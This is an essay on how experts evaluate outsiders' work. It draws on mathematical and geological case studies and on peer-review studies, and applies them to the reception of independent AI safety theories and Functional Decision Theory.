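Nobody has established whether Landry's theory is right, so it is unclear whether the people who stopped reading it made a mistake. Such decisions are easier to study in mathematics, because once specialists accept a proof, it is possible to tell which early readers judged it well. The table sorts six cases from mathematics and one from geology by the author's standing and whether the intended readers knew the work's language.

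| Author's standing | Familiar language | Unfamiliar language |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Zhang, 2013: referees confirmed his theorem in about three weeks. Royen, 2014: most specialists missed his proof for over a year | Grassmann, 1844 and 1862: few mathematicians read either version of his book. Heegner, 1952: number theorists discounted his proof until the late 1960s |
| Mixed | Wegener, 1912: most geologists rejected continental drift for about 50 years | De Branges, 1984: a seminar in Leningrad confirmed his proof within months |
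| High | Most work by established researchers | Mochizuki, 2012: specialists studied his proof, and many rejected it |

These cases show what readers objected to and what changed their minds. They can't show how often outsiders are right, because people remember them for the importance of the ideas. Zhang and Royen are classified the same way on standing and language but had very different receptions, so those two factors can't be the whole explanation.

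### Zhang's theorem on prime gaps

In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer in his fifties at the University of New Hampshire, sent a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Mathematicians had long suspected that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are only two apart, such as 11 and 13. Zhang proved a weaker result, that for some gap smaller than 70 million, infinitely many pairs of primes are exactly that far apart. Nobody had proved this for any fixed gap before.

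Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013) describes Zhang as virtually unknown to the experts. He had struggled to find an academic job after his doctorate in 1991, and had worked as an accountant and in a sandwich shop. He had excellent training, however. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey* quotes the mathematician Peter Sarnak as saying "Nobody knew him", but Sarnak had also met Zhang's old adviser in China, who considered Zhang the most promising student of his year.

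*Prime Numbers*, Friedlander's 2015 article for the American Mathematical Society, gives a referee's account of what happened next. The editor asked several specialists for quick opinions. Friedlander replied within a day that the paper looked serious, and the others also thought it had a real chance of being correct. But each suggested that somebody else check it in detail. Friedlander and his colleague Henryk Iwaniec refused too, first separately and then together.

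The referees changed their minds on 4 May, because the result would be very important and the ideas seemed likely to work. They spent several long days in Princeton checking every line and sent their report around 8 May. The Aperiodical's *"Bounded gaps between primes" by Yitang Zhang now available* reports that the journal accepted a revised version on 21 May, just under five weeks after the paper arrived.

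The referees could work quickly partly because they already knew what a proof would need. When primes are divided by a number d, the possible remainders turn up about equally often. For example, dividing any prime above 5 by 10 leaves 1, 3, 7 or 9. Existing theorems established this evenness, on average, for d up to about the square root of the primes. In a paper that circulated in 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that going even slightly beyond the square root would prove that some fixed gap between primes recurs infinitely often. The best specialists tried to extend the theorems that far and failed.

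Zhang got past the square root for values of d with no large prime factors, and adapted the 2005 method to need only those values. He built on Friedlander and Iwaniec's own work from the 1980s. Very few steps in his proof were therefore unfamiliar to his readers, although the steps were hard and not many people could check them.

Zhang also made his proof easier to check. He knew nobody who could check it for him, so he spent two months rechecking it before submitting it. Andrew Granville, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that Zhang had "nailed down every detail so no one will doubt him". In *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, Goldston called Zhang's 55-page paper detailed and precise, but still expected other mathematicians to spend a few months looking for errors before anyone could fully accept it.

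The filter worked imperfectly. The paper was clear and addressed a famous problem, and the journal took it seriously, but the editor nearly ran out of willing referees. Friedlander was sure that almost any of the other experts would have agreed if the editor had pressed harder. He and Iwaniec had the advantage of being in the same place and having each other's company.

### Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality

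Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality after specialists had worked on it for decades, and most of them didn't notice. The inequality concerns measurements that follow a bell curve. Suppose 95% of people fall within a range of weights centred on the average, and 95% fall within a similar range of heights. If weight and height were unrelated, 90.25% of people would fall within both ranges. Under the inequality, a relationship between the two can raise this share but never lower it. Mathematicians had already proved simple cases like this one, but Royen's proof covers any number of measurements, split into two groups.

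In *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture*, Royen (2014) multiplied the correlations between two groups of measurements by a number that rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the groups are independent, so the chance that every measurement falls within its range is the product of the chances for each group, and at 1 it is the true chance. Royen only had to show that this chance never falls as the number rises. He used a Laplace transform, a standard tool for turning a difficult function into an easier one, to write the chance's rate of change as a sum of terms that are never negative.

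According to Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017), any graduate student in statistics could follow the arguments in Royen's proof. Royen found the key step on 17 July 2014 and had a first draft by that evening. He typed the paper in Microsoft Word because he didn't know LaTeX, which most mathematicians use. He posted it on arXiv the next month and e-mailed it to Donald Richards, a statistician who had spent 30 years on the problem. Richards said he "knew instantly that it was solved". He told colleagues and helped Royen retype the paper in LaTeX.

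Other experts seemed dismissive. Several false proofs had already circulated, including two on arXiv since 2010. In 2015 a colleague sent the mathematician Bo'az Klartag three supposed proofs in one e-mail. Klartag checked one, found a mistake and set aside the other two, including Royen's, for lack of time.

Royen also published in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, which few of the experts knew and which listed him as an editor. He had no career to advance and didn't want to wait for a top journal's slow reviewing. His first version wasn't in TeX, so it would also have failed the first test on Scott Aaronson's list. StatsChat's *Briefly* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, calls the format, the journal, the short proof and the elementary methods reasonable grounds for not hurrying to read such a paper, although in this case the proof was correct.

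It is odd to hold a proof's shortness against it, though, because a short proof takes much less time to check. A short proof of a famous result may be less likely to be right, since so many people would have had to miss it. Royen's paper was about seven pages long, while *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (Latała and Matlak, 2015) describes two other recent attempts as very long and difficult to check. Those were probably the other two in Klartag's e-mail, and if so, he could have checked Royen's with much less effort.

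The news spread mainly because of Latała and Matlak. They called Royen's method simple but hadn't found his paper especially easy to read. He had proved the result for a broader family, the multivariate gamma distributions, and expected readers to know their properties and fill in some calculations. Latała and Matlak reorganised the proof, kept only the bell-curve case and added the missing details. Klartag later co-edited the 2017 volume in which their version appeared.

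How familiar Royen's language was depended on the reader. His tools came from statistics, and he had used them for years on drug-trial data. Many people working on the problem thought of it as geometry. One of them, Loren Pitt, told Quanta Magazine that Royen's approach was "diametrically opposed to what I had in mind". LaTeX made the paper look more professional, but it didn't make the argument easier for a geometer to follow.

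Even after the new version appeared in December 2015, the news travelled slowly. A statistician in Heidelberg, 65 miles from Royen's old university, didn't hear until July 2016, and another in Philadelphia still hadn't heard in early 2017.

The comparison with Zhang suggests that Royen's choice of journal mattered for more than prestige. Zhang's editor could keep asking specialists until one agreed to read the paper, while Royen and Richards were e-mailing people who had no duty to reply. By not publishing in a leading statistics journal, Royen gave up the one channel in which it was somebody's job to find him a reader. The cases also differed in other ways, including the recent false proofs, so nobody can be sure that such a journal would have saved his paper from being overlooked.

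### Grassmann writes his book twice

Unlike Zhang and Royen, who answered questions that specialists were already asking, Hermann Grassmann offered mathematicians a new subject. He was a schoolteacher in Stettin, then part of Prussia, and had studied theology, languages and philosophy in Berlin, apparently without taking any mathematics courses. His 1844 book on what he called the theory of extension, or *Ausdehnungslehre*, contained much of what students now learn as linear algebra, including spaces with any number of dimensions.

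Grassmann's readers had to get through a lot of abstract discussion before they reached his new science. He began by dividing all of mathematics into four branches, according to whether its objects came from equal or different elements and whether they arose continuously or in separate steps. He then set out a general theory of "forms" that was supposed to underlie every branch. He acknowledged in the book that mathematicians disliked this kind of discussion, but he thought a new science needed it.

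The most important reader was August Möbius, a respected geometer whose work was related to Grassmann's. In *The Unity of Logic, Pedagogy and Foundations in Grassmann's Mathematical Work* (2004), the historian Albert Lewis quotes the 1845 letter in which Möbius declined to review Grassmann's book. Möbius said he wasn't competent to judge its philosophical part. He had tried several times to study the book, but "the great philosophical generality" stopped him each time. Without his review, most mathematicians ignored the book.

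Möbius took Grassmann seriously and suggested that he enter a prize competition on a problem of Leibniz's. Grassmann won in 1846, though he was the only entrant. Möbius, who was a judge, complained again that Grassmann introduced abstract ideas without giving readers an intuitive way to understand them. He added an essay to the printed version that explained Grassmann's strangest quantities as abbreviations for things a reader could picture, according to a biographical article on MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics.

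In 1847 the Prussian education ministry asked the mathematician Ernst Kummer for his opinion of Grassmann's prize essay. MacTutor's *Hermann Günter Grassmann* quotes his verdict, "commendably good material expressed in a deficient form". Kummer had read the essay and liked its content, but his verdict still effectively ended Grassmann's hopes of a professorship.

Grassmann eventually rewrote the whole book. In the 1862 version he dropped the division of mathematics and the general theory of forms, assumed ordinary arithmetic from the start, and arranged the material in the style of Euclid, with definitions, theorems and proofs. He did this reluctantly, maintaining in the foreword that the first version went deeper but conceding that mathematicians would find the second easier.

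The new version of Grassmann's work did no better. Relatively few mathematicians, even in Germany, knew either version in the early 1870s, according to Rowe's *On the Reception of Grassmann's Work in Germany during the 1870's*. This casts serious doubt on the view that restating an idea in accepted terms will get it read.

One explanation is that Grassmann addressed only one of his readers' complaints. They had called the first book too philosophical, and he took the philosophy out. But Möbius had also asked for intuition, and in the 1862 book Grassmann moved the explanations and motives for his choices into separate remarks. The new book was more orthodox, but readers who had found the first too abstract may have found it no easier to picture.

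Mathematicians also neglected Grassmann's theory because few of them felt they needed it. Grassmann had tried to show its uses. In 1840 he wrote a 200-page essay on the tides for a teaching examination, using methods simpler than the standard ones, and the examiners passed it without noticing what was new. He also published a theory of electrodynamics in 1845. But physicists could already handle these problems in other ways, so people could put off learning his system.

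The mathematician Burali-Forti blamed Grassmann's abstract style for the slow spread of his methods. He contrasted them with quaternions, a rival system introduced by William Rowan Hamilton in 1843, which Hamilton's contemporaries soon knew and used. Hamilton also asked people to learn new terms, including "scalar" and "vector", but he was already a knighted professor and Ireland's Royal Astronomer. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to Grassmann's style and how much to his position.

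In his 1862 foreword, which MacTutor's *Grassmann* reproduces in part, Grassmann predicted that his ideas would return, "perhaps in a new form", even if they lay unused for another seventeen years. He was roughly right. Hermann Hankel, Felix Klein, Giuseppe Peano, Alfred North Whitehead and later Élie Cartan all drew on his work. By then he had put much of his effort into Sanskrit and the history of languages, where scholars recognised him much sooner.

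### Heegner and a gap that hardly existed

Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin who had worked in radio engineering, published a solution in 1952 to a problem that went back to Gauss. His mathematical language was unfamiliar because it had gone out of fashion.

Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If the square root of −5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians knew of nine systems built on the square root of a negative number in which factorisation remains unique. By 1934 they had proved that there could be at most one more, and Heegner claimed that there were none.

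He reduced the hardest part to finding whole numbers x and y that satisfy

2x(x³ + 1) = y²

The six solutions (x, y) are (0, 0), (−1, 0), (1, ±2) and (2, ±6). They correspond to six of the nine known systems, and the other three are easier to handle, so the problem was solved if the reduction was sound.

Number theorists doubted the reduction. Heegner had relied on Heinrich Weber's algebra textbook, written around 1900, and they believed he had used a claim Weber never proved. Bryan Birch, who later developed Heegner's methods, wrote in *Heegner Points* (2004) that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. Unlike Grassmann's readers, Heegner's had a specific mathematical objection, but few of them could tell whether it was fatal.

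Heegner died in 1965. Within two years, Alan Baker and Harold Stark had each published a proof that other mathematicians accepted. Stark's proof had much in common with Heegner's, and in *On the "Gap" in a Theorem of Heegner* (1969), he showed that the missing step was minor and that Heegner's argument was essentially right. Number theorists now use "Heegner points" as a standard tool.

Rewriting the paper would probably not have been enough to get Heegner's proof accepted in 1952. He needed someone to find the disputed step and check it, which few people will do for an unknown author if they have heard that the proof is wrong. Stark had a reason to check it because he had just solved the same problem himself.

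### De Branges takes his proof to Leningrad

Louis de Branges had a professorship at Purdue University and a reputation for announcing proofs that turned out to be wrong. In early 1984 he claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture, which was then 68 years old. It concerns functions that map a disc onto a flat region without ever sending two points to the same place. One can write such a function, suitably scaled, as

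f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

The conjecture is that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. Mathematicians had proved it only for coefficients up to a₆.

De Branges's proof was part of a book manuscript of nearly 400 pages and relied on methods from functional analysis that most specialists in the conjecture didn't use. Few of them wanted to work through it, given his record. But at his request, Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue, tested a crucial inequality by computer and found that it held in the cases he tried. Gautschi then telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such inequalities, who realised that he and George Gasper had already proved it in 1976.

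That spring de Branges visited Leningrad, where a seminar on this branch of mathematics went through the proof with him over several long sessions. He had actually proved a stronger conjecture, which Isaak Milin, a member of the seminar, had proposed in 1971. The seminar confirmed the argument and helped him restate it with tools that specialists had known since the 1920s. The version he published in 1985 was only 16 pages.

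The seminar did for de Branges roughly what Latała and Matlak did for Royen. In both cases, people who knew the problem well kept the part of the work they found important and removed the general framework, which mattered to the author. De Branges had the advantage of being there to answer questions. It seems unlikely that Royen, a retired statistician who wrote his proof in Word, could have arranged such a visit.

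### Mochizuki and the *abc* conjecture

Specialists will make a great effort to learn an author's own terminology if the author is eminent enough. Shinichi Mochizuki, a professor at Kyoto University, had already proved an important conjecture in number theory when he posted four papers on his website in August 2012, in which he claimed to prove the *abc* conjecture, among other results. The papers ran to about 500 pages and used a theory he had built largely alone, with terms such as "Hodge theatres" and "alien arithmetic holomorphic structures".

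The conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c that have no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than 32. The conjecture says that c is rarely much larger than this product. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, c is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

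Mathematicians organised workshops on the papers, but many who attended still could not follow the central argument. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent most of a week in Kyoto discussing it with Mochizuki. Both specialised in closely related areas, and Scholze received a Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, later that year. Their paper *Why abc Is Still a Conjecture* (2018) locates the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where Mochizuki works with many copies of the same mathematical objects. They argue that if one keeps proper track of how the copies relate, the inequality he needs no longer follows.

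Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory into a different one. He said they had treated copies of an object as identical, when his argument depended on keeping them distinct. Scholze and Stix considered their simplifications harmless and thought his answer did not repair the disputed step.

In 2021 a journal published by Mochizuki's institute printed the papers. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, though other editors handled the submission. Publication persuaded few of the doubters, and by the end of 2025 neither side had conceded. By then Mochizuki had publicly supported rewriting the theory in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

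Mochizuki's standing got him years of attention from some of the best people in the field, which neither Grassmann nor Heegner had, but it didn't get him agreement. After the week in Kyoto, other mathematicians could concentrate on one disputed corollary instead of 500 pages, because two people had learned enough of his terminology to say where they thought the proof failed.

### Wegener's missing force

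In the natural sciences, people can fully understand an outsider's theory and still have good reasons to reject it. Alfred Wegener, a respected German meteorologist and polar explorer with little standing among geologists, argued in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since drifted apart. He pointed to evidence that any geologist could follow: the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, and similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic.

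The strongest objection to Wegener's theory of continental drift was that he couldn't explain what moved the continents. He suggested that one force pushed them away from the poles and another came from the tides. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak to drive continents through solid rock. Wegener's estimate of how fast the continents move was also about a hundred times too high. Geologists at a 1926 meeting in New York were mostly hostile, and some accused him of picking out the evidence that suited him.

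Better wording would not have answered Jeffreys, though a better mechanism might have. Soon afterwards, in the late 1920s, Arthur Holmes, an established geologist, proposed that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents along. This was much closer to the modern view, but it changed few minds, and nobody could yet observe such currents or test the idea. The lack of a mechanism was probably not geologists' only reason for resisting drift, since they had accepted the ice ages before anyone could explain what caused them.

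Geologists changed their minds about Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1960s, more than three decades after his death. Ships had by then measured the magnetism of the ocean floor and found a striped pattern, which Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained in 1963. New rock forms at mid-ocean ridges, becomes magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves outwards on both sides. Because the field reverses from time to time, the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Surveys over the next few years found that they did.

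## How often do filters turn away good work?

Stories like Heegner's can't show how often readers turn away good work, because people only tell them about ideas that were later accepted. Most rejected ideas that were wrong have been forgotten, and nobody knows about the good ones that were never accepted.

Counting the good ideas that experts first rejected and later accepted doesn't show how many good ideas they rejected, because the count leaves out those that were never accepted. Suppose historians can name 20 such ideas. Experts would have rejected 40 good ideas in total if half of the rejected ones eventually won acceptance, but 1,000 if only one in fifty did. To work out what share of good ideas experts rejected, historians would also need to know how many experts accepted straight away.

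Stories about peer review have the same problem. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is novel research worth doing?* that case studies tend to focus on new work that reviewers failed to value. In one of their examples, *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, a fundamental force, as "too removed from reality". A fairer method is to find out what happened to everything submitted to a journal or competition, good and bad.

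### A thousand manuscripts at three medical journals

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. These journals accepted only 62 of them, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014). Other journals published most of the rest, bringing the total published to 808, and Siler and colleagues compared how often other researchers cited these papers.

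On the whole, the editors and reviewers chose well. Among the rejected manuscripts, those the editors desk-rejected later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. Manuscripts that reviewers scored lower also received fewer citations, whether or not the journal accepted them.

However, the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited articles, roughly the top 2%. Editors had desk-rejected 12 of the 14.

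The rejection of all 14 most-cited articles suggests that the editors weren't very good at spotting outstanding work, but it doesn't show that they were prejudiced against it. The journals accepted about 8% of the manuscripts that were eventually published, so if they had chosen at random, they would still have rejected all 14 about one time in three. By Physics Today's count, they also desk-rejected more than 70% of everything they received, so about ten desk rejections in any group of 14 would be normal. But if the most-cited articles had been three times as likely as the average one to be accepted, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been only about 3%.

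Some of the 14 rejections may also have been reasonable. A journal for practising doctors can decline an excellent laboratory study because its readers couldn't use it. Other journals published all 14, so the work wasn't lost. Any permanent losses are more likely among the 200 manuscripts that the researchers couldn't find published anywhere, and nobody knows how many of those were good.

Luck probably accounts for some desk rejections. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a single editor usually decides quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a skim of the text. When several editors of the same journal independently screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly, and they disagreed mainly over subjective criteria such as novelty and likely interest.

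Editors may also rely on cues that reviewers ignore. *The relationship between manuscript title structure and success* reports that editors at an ecology journal were much less likely to send a paper for review if its title contained the scientific name of a species. Once a paper reached reviewers, a species name made no difference. The editors may have been using a cue unrelated to quality. Or papers about one species may have been weaker or narrower on average, and the editors may have correctly removed the worst of them, so that the rest did as well as any other papers. The reviewers' decisions are consistent with both explanations.

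### Are novel papers harder to publish?

Outsiders often believe that experts reject their work because it is too new. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied how new work fares, using 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it by the number of new pairs and the distance between the paired journals. Only 11% of articles had any new pair. They classed articles that scored in the top 1% of their field as highly novel.

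For the first three years, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most-cited 1% in their field. From the fourth year on they were more likely to be, and after 14 years their odds were 40% higher. Moderately novel articles had no clear advantage until at least the ninth year. Novel articles were more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own.

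Highly novel articles also appeared in less prominent journals, with impact factors 18% lower than for comparable ordinary articles. A journal's impact factor measures how often researchers cite its recent articles. Readers who judge work by its journal or early citations will therefore tend to undervalue novel research.

Novelty is a poor cue by itself, though. Highly novel articles have 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1%, which means that about 1.4% of them do. Someone who read only highly novel articles would still have to read about 70 to find one in the top 1%.

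Wang and colleagues had no data on rejected manuscripts, so they couldn't tell whether novel articles ended up in less prominent journals because prominent ones rejected them or because their authors never submitted there. Teplitskiy and colleagues could examine the decisions directly, because publishers gave them review records from the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences.

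Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured novelty by unusual pairs of journals in the reference list. They measured conventionality by how common the typical pair was, so a manuscript could score highly on both if it added a few surprising references to a mostly standard list.

The journals were more likely to accept novel work, contrary to the usual complaint. They accepted 32% of the 27,323 manuscripts in the sample. Other things being equal, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Reviewers showed little preference either way, but editors favoured novelty. At *Cell*, among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, the most novel fifth had an advantage of 18.1 percentage points.

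Conventionality mattered more. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points above the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* favored less conventional work. Manuscripts that cited a wide range of journals did worse overall. So most of these journals welcomed a new combination of ideas if the rest of the paper was familiar.

The main weakness is missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually needed a published version to measure a manuscript's novelty, so they left out most manuscripts that no journal published. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing. For the physical sciences, they could use 6,785 of the 44,350 manuscripts they began with.

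An invented example shows how this could make journals seem to prefer novel work when they don't. Suppose journals accept 20% of both novel and ordinary manuscripts, and that 40% of the rejected novel ones and 60% of the rejected ordinary ones later appear elsewhere.

| Per 1,000 submitted | Accepted | Rejected, published elsewhere | Missing from the sample | Apparent acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
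| Novel | 200 | 320 | 480 | 38% |
| Ordinary | 200 | 480 | 320 | 29% |

Novel manuscripts would seem to have a nine-point advantage, larger than the one Teplitskiy and colleagues found. They considered serious bias unlikely, because novelty also predicted acceptance when they measured it in the original files submitted to *Cell*. This makes it less likely that changes made during review explain the result. But the check seems to include only manuscripts that also had a published version, in which case it can't show what happened to the others.

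### Proposals without results

Evaluators seem less friendly to novelty when they judge plans instead of finished research. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. As evaluators, 142 of the school's researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. They couldn't see who had written the proposals.

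A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published medical literature. After adjusting for topic, the author's record and other features, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points below the least novel. This drop was mainly among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

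This estimate is fragile because it comes from only 689 of the scores, and without adjustments the difference shrinks to 0.25 points, which could be chance. Boudreau and colleagues tried many combinations of adjustments and found that adding more generally made the penalty larger, so they believed it was real. But they couldn't assign novelty at random or rule out that highly novel proposals were less promising on average and deserved lower scores.

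The experiment gives much better evidence about the evaluators, because proposals were assigned to them at random. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems. These specialists were also harder on anonymous work by fellow scientists, so a harsh review from the nearest expert isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice against outsiders.

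The choice of evaluators still matters a great deal. Of the 150 proposals, only the top 12 won a prize. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by the scores of the closest experts alone, the average proposal moved about 32 places.

Teplitskiy and colleagues use a model by Gross and Bergstrom to suggest why journals and grant competitions might treat novelty differently. A surprising claim is one that readers don't yet believe. A finished paper contains results that may change their minds, while a proposal has only the idea. Unbiased evaluators could therefore welcome surprising papers but turn down surprising proposals.

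### Work that outsiders never attempt

Counting rejected manuscripts misses the work that people never do because they expect a poor reception. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found a way to detect some of it. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived.

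After a star's death, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everybody else published 8.6% more. The increase came largely from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. It was also concentrated in papers that later became highly cited:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
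| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three figures could be due to chance. The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's central topics, but they drew on research from outside it and tended not to cite the dead scientist.

Few of the stars had the means to keep rivals out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure. The increase was larger where the star had been more eminent, which fits this explanation but also fits a less troubling one, that a brilliant scientist answers the best questions first and leaves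 newcomers little to do.

Azoulay and colleagues found suggestive evidence that, after a star scientist died, fewer newcomers entered subfields whose members often worked together or agreed closely on methods. Close colleagues may have kept outsiders away. They warned against applying their results to sciences organised differently from biomedicine, such as pure mathematics, with its very small teams. Much theoretical work on AI safety probably resembles mathematics more than biomedicine in this respect. But it is probably still true in general that a filter can prevent good work without anybody rejecting it.

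### Citations as a measure of good work

All these studies except the grant experiment rely at least in part on citations to judge which work was good. Citations measure how much people use a piece of research, not whether it is true. A convenient laboratory method can collect thousands of citations, and critics have to cite a mistaken claim to refute it. Heegner's proof was correct, but it would probably have scored badly by this measure for 15 years.

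Filters also affect the citation counts that researchers use to test how well filters work. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* lists three ways rejection can affect a paper's count: people cite articles in prominent journals partly because of the journal, reviewers' comments may improve a manuscript, and a rejected manuscript comes out later.

This weakens the evidence in the editors' favour at the three medical journals. Desk-rejected manuscripts may have received fewer citations partly because their authors got no comments from reviewers. The same problem makes the 14 most-cited articles more impressive, because they were cited so often without the prestige of the journals that rejected them, although some may have appeared in equally prominent journals.

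Researchers can judge quality more directly. Lee, Boyd and colleagues (2006), in *Predictors of publication*, assessed the methodological quality of manuscripts submitted to the same three medical journals. This takes far more work than counting citations and requires agreed standards, which exist for clinical trials but not for theories about future AI systems.

### From medical journals to AI safety theory

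Nearly everyone in these studies was a trained scientist writing in standard language. The newcomers who entered a subfield after its star scientist died were outsiders only in that they came from another part of science, and many were on the staff of American medical schools. The studies therefore provide little evidence about somebody like Forrest Landry, who had neither a university post nor a shared vocabulary. The novelty measures score pairs of cited journals, so they would also fail for many such authors, whose work cites no journals.

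The grant experiment is probably the closest comparison, because a theory about future AI systems, like a grant proposal, usually comes without results to show a sceptical reader. The main exception is a theory with a proof that readers can check, as Zhang's editor found. So the journals' preference for novel work is weak evidence that AI safety researchers would welcome a novel theory, and the much stronger preference for conventional references is a bad sign for authors who work alone.

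Compared with submissions to *The Lancet*, a smaller share of unaffiliated theorists' work is probably good, but readers probably turn away a larger share of that good work because an unknown name, an odd format and private terms all count against it. There seems to be no published count of either share, so any figure for them is a guess, including those in the illustrative cost model.

A study could begin to count how often filters turn away good work by using LessWrong's public page of rejected submissions. Suppose readers carefully checked 600 rejected theories chosen at random and found no good ones. They could then be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 200 of the rejected theories was good, provided they could recognise a good theory. To test that, the study's organisers could mix in some sound but little-known papers, rewritten in unfamiliar terms and without their authors'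 names, and see how many the readers picked out.

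## What happened when AI safety ideas were restated in academic terms?

Researchers have rewritten several ideas from MIRI and the AI safety forums as academic papers. Comparing the versions shows what reviewers accepted and what the rewriting left out. The comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because the new versions usually also had new proofs, experiments or authors.

### Functional decision theory

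Decision theorists study which choice is rational given what a person believes and wants. They often test their theories on Newcomb's problem, in which a clear box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take just that box.

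Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news. Taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so you take one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you consider only what your act can bring about. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure that may also be running elsewhere, such as in a predictor's mind. She asks what would happen if that procedure gave a different output. In Newcomb's problem, if her procedure outputs "one box", an accurate predictor will have foreseen this and filled the box, so she takes one box.

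Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published an edited version of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of them and the editors rejected it.

Schwarz thought some of FDT's advice "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, once. Schwarz would pay. An FDT agent refuses, because a blackmailer who is good at predicting people would rarely have targeted someone who refuses. But Schwarz didn't count this disagreement as a reason to reject the paper, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in papers that do get published. His main complaints were these:

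- Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes asked what would happen if you took one box, and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. The answers can differ. If you can see that the box is empty, taking it gets you nothing, but if FDT recommended taking it, it would probably have been full.
- A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gives a different output means supposing something mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. FDT therefore needs a special account of such suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares had none.
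- They repeatedly wrote that FDT "outperforms" its rivals, without a neutral measure of performance.
- They didn't mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.
- Their criticisms of EDT and CDT were mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken.

Schwarz denied that the editors had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. He said that leading philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds. He was defending his own report, and he prefers CDT, so his denial isn't conclusive. But his complaints about the paper are specific, and few concern unfamiliar words.

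*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a different paper on the same theory, did much better. It presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, which had once been voted the second-best journal in the field, according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Ben Levinstein was a decision theorist with university posts, and Soares was an author of both papers. The two papers were parallel attempts to explain one theory. The second was not a rewrite of the rejected one, since MIRI's *New paper* (2017) had announced a draft of it in March 2017, months before the rejected paper appeared online.

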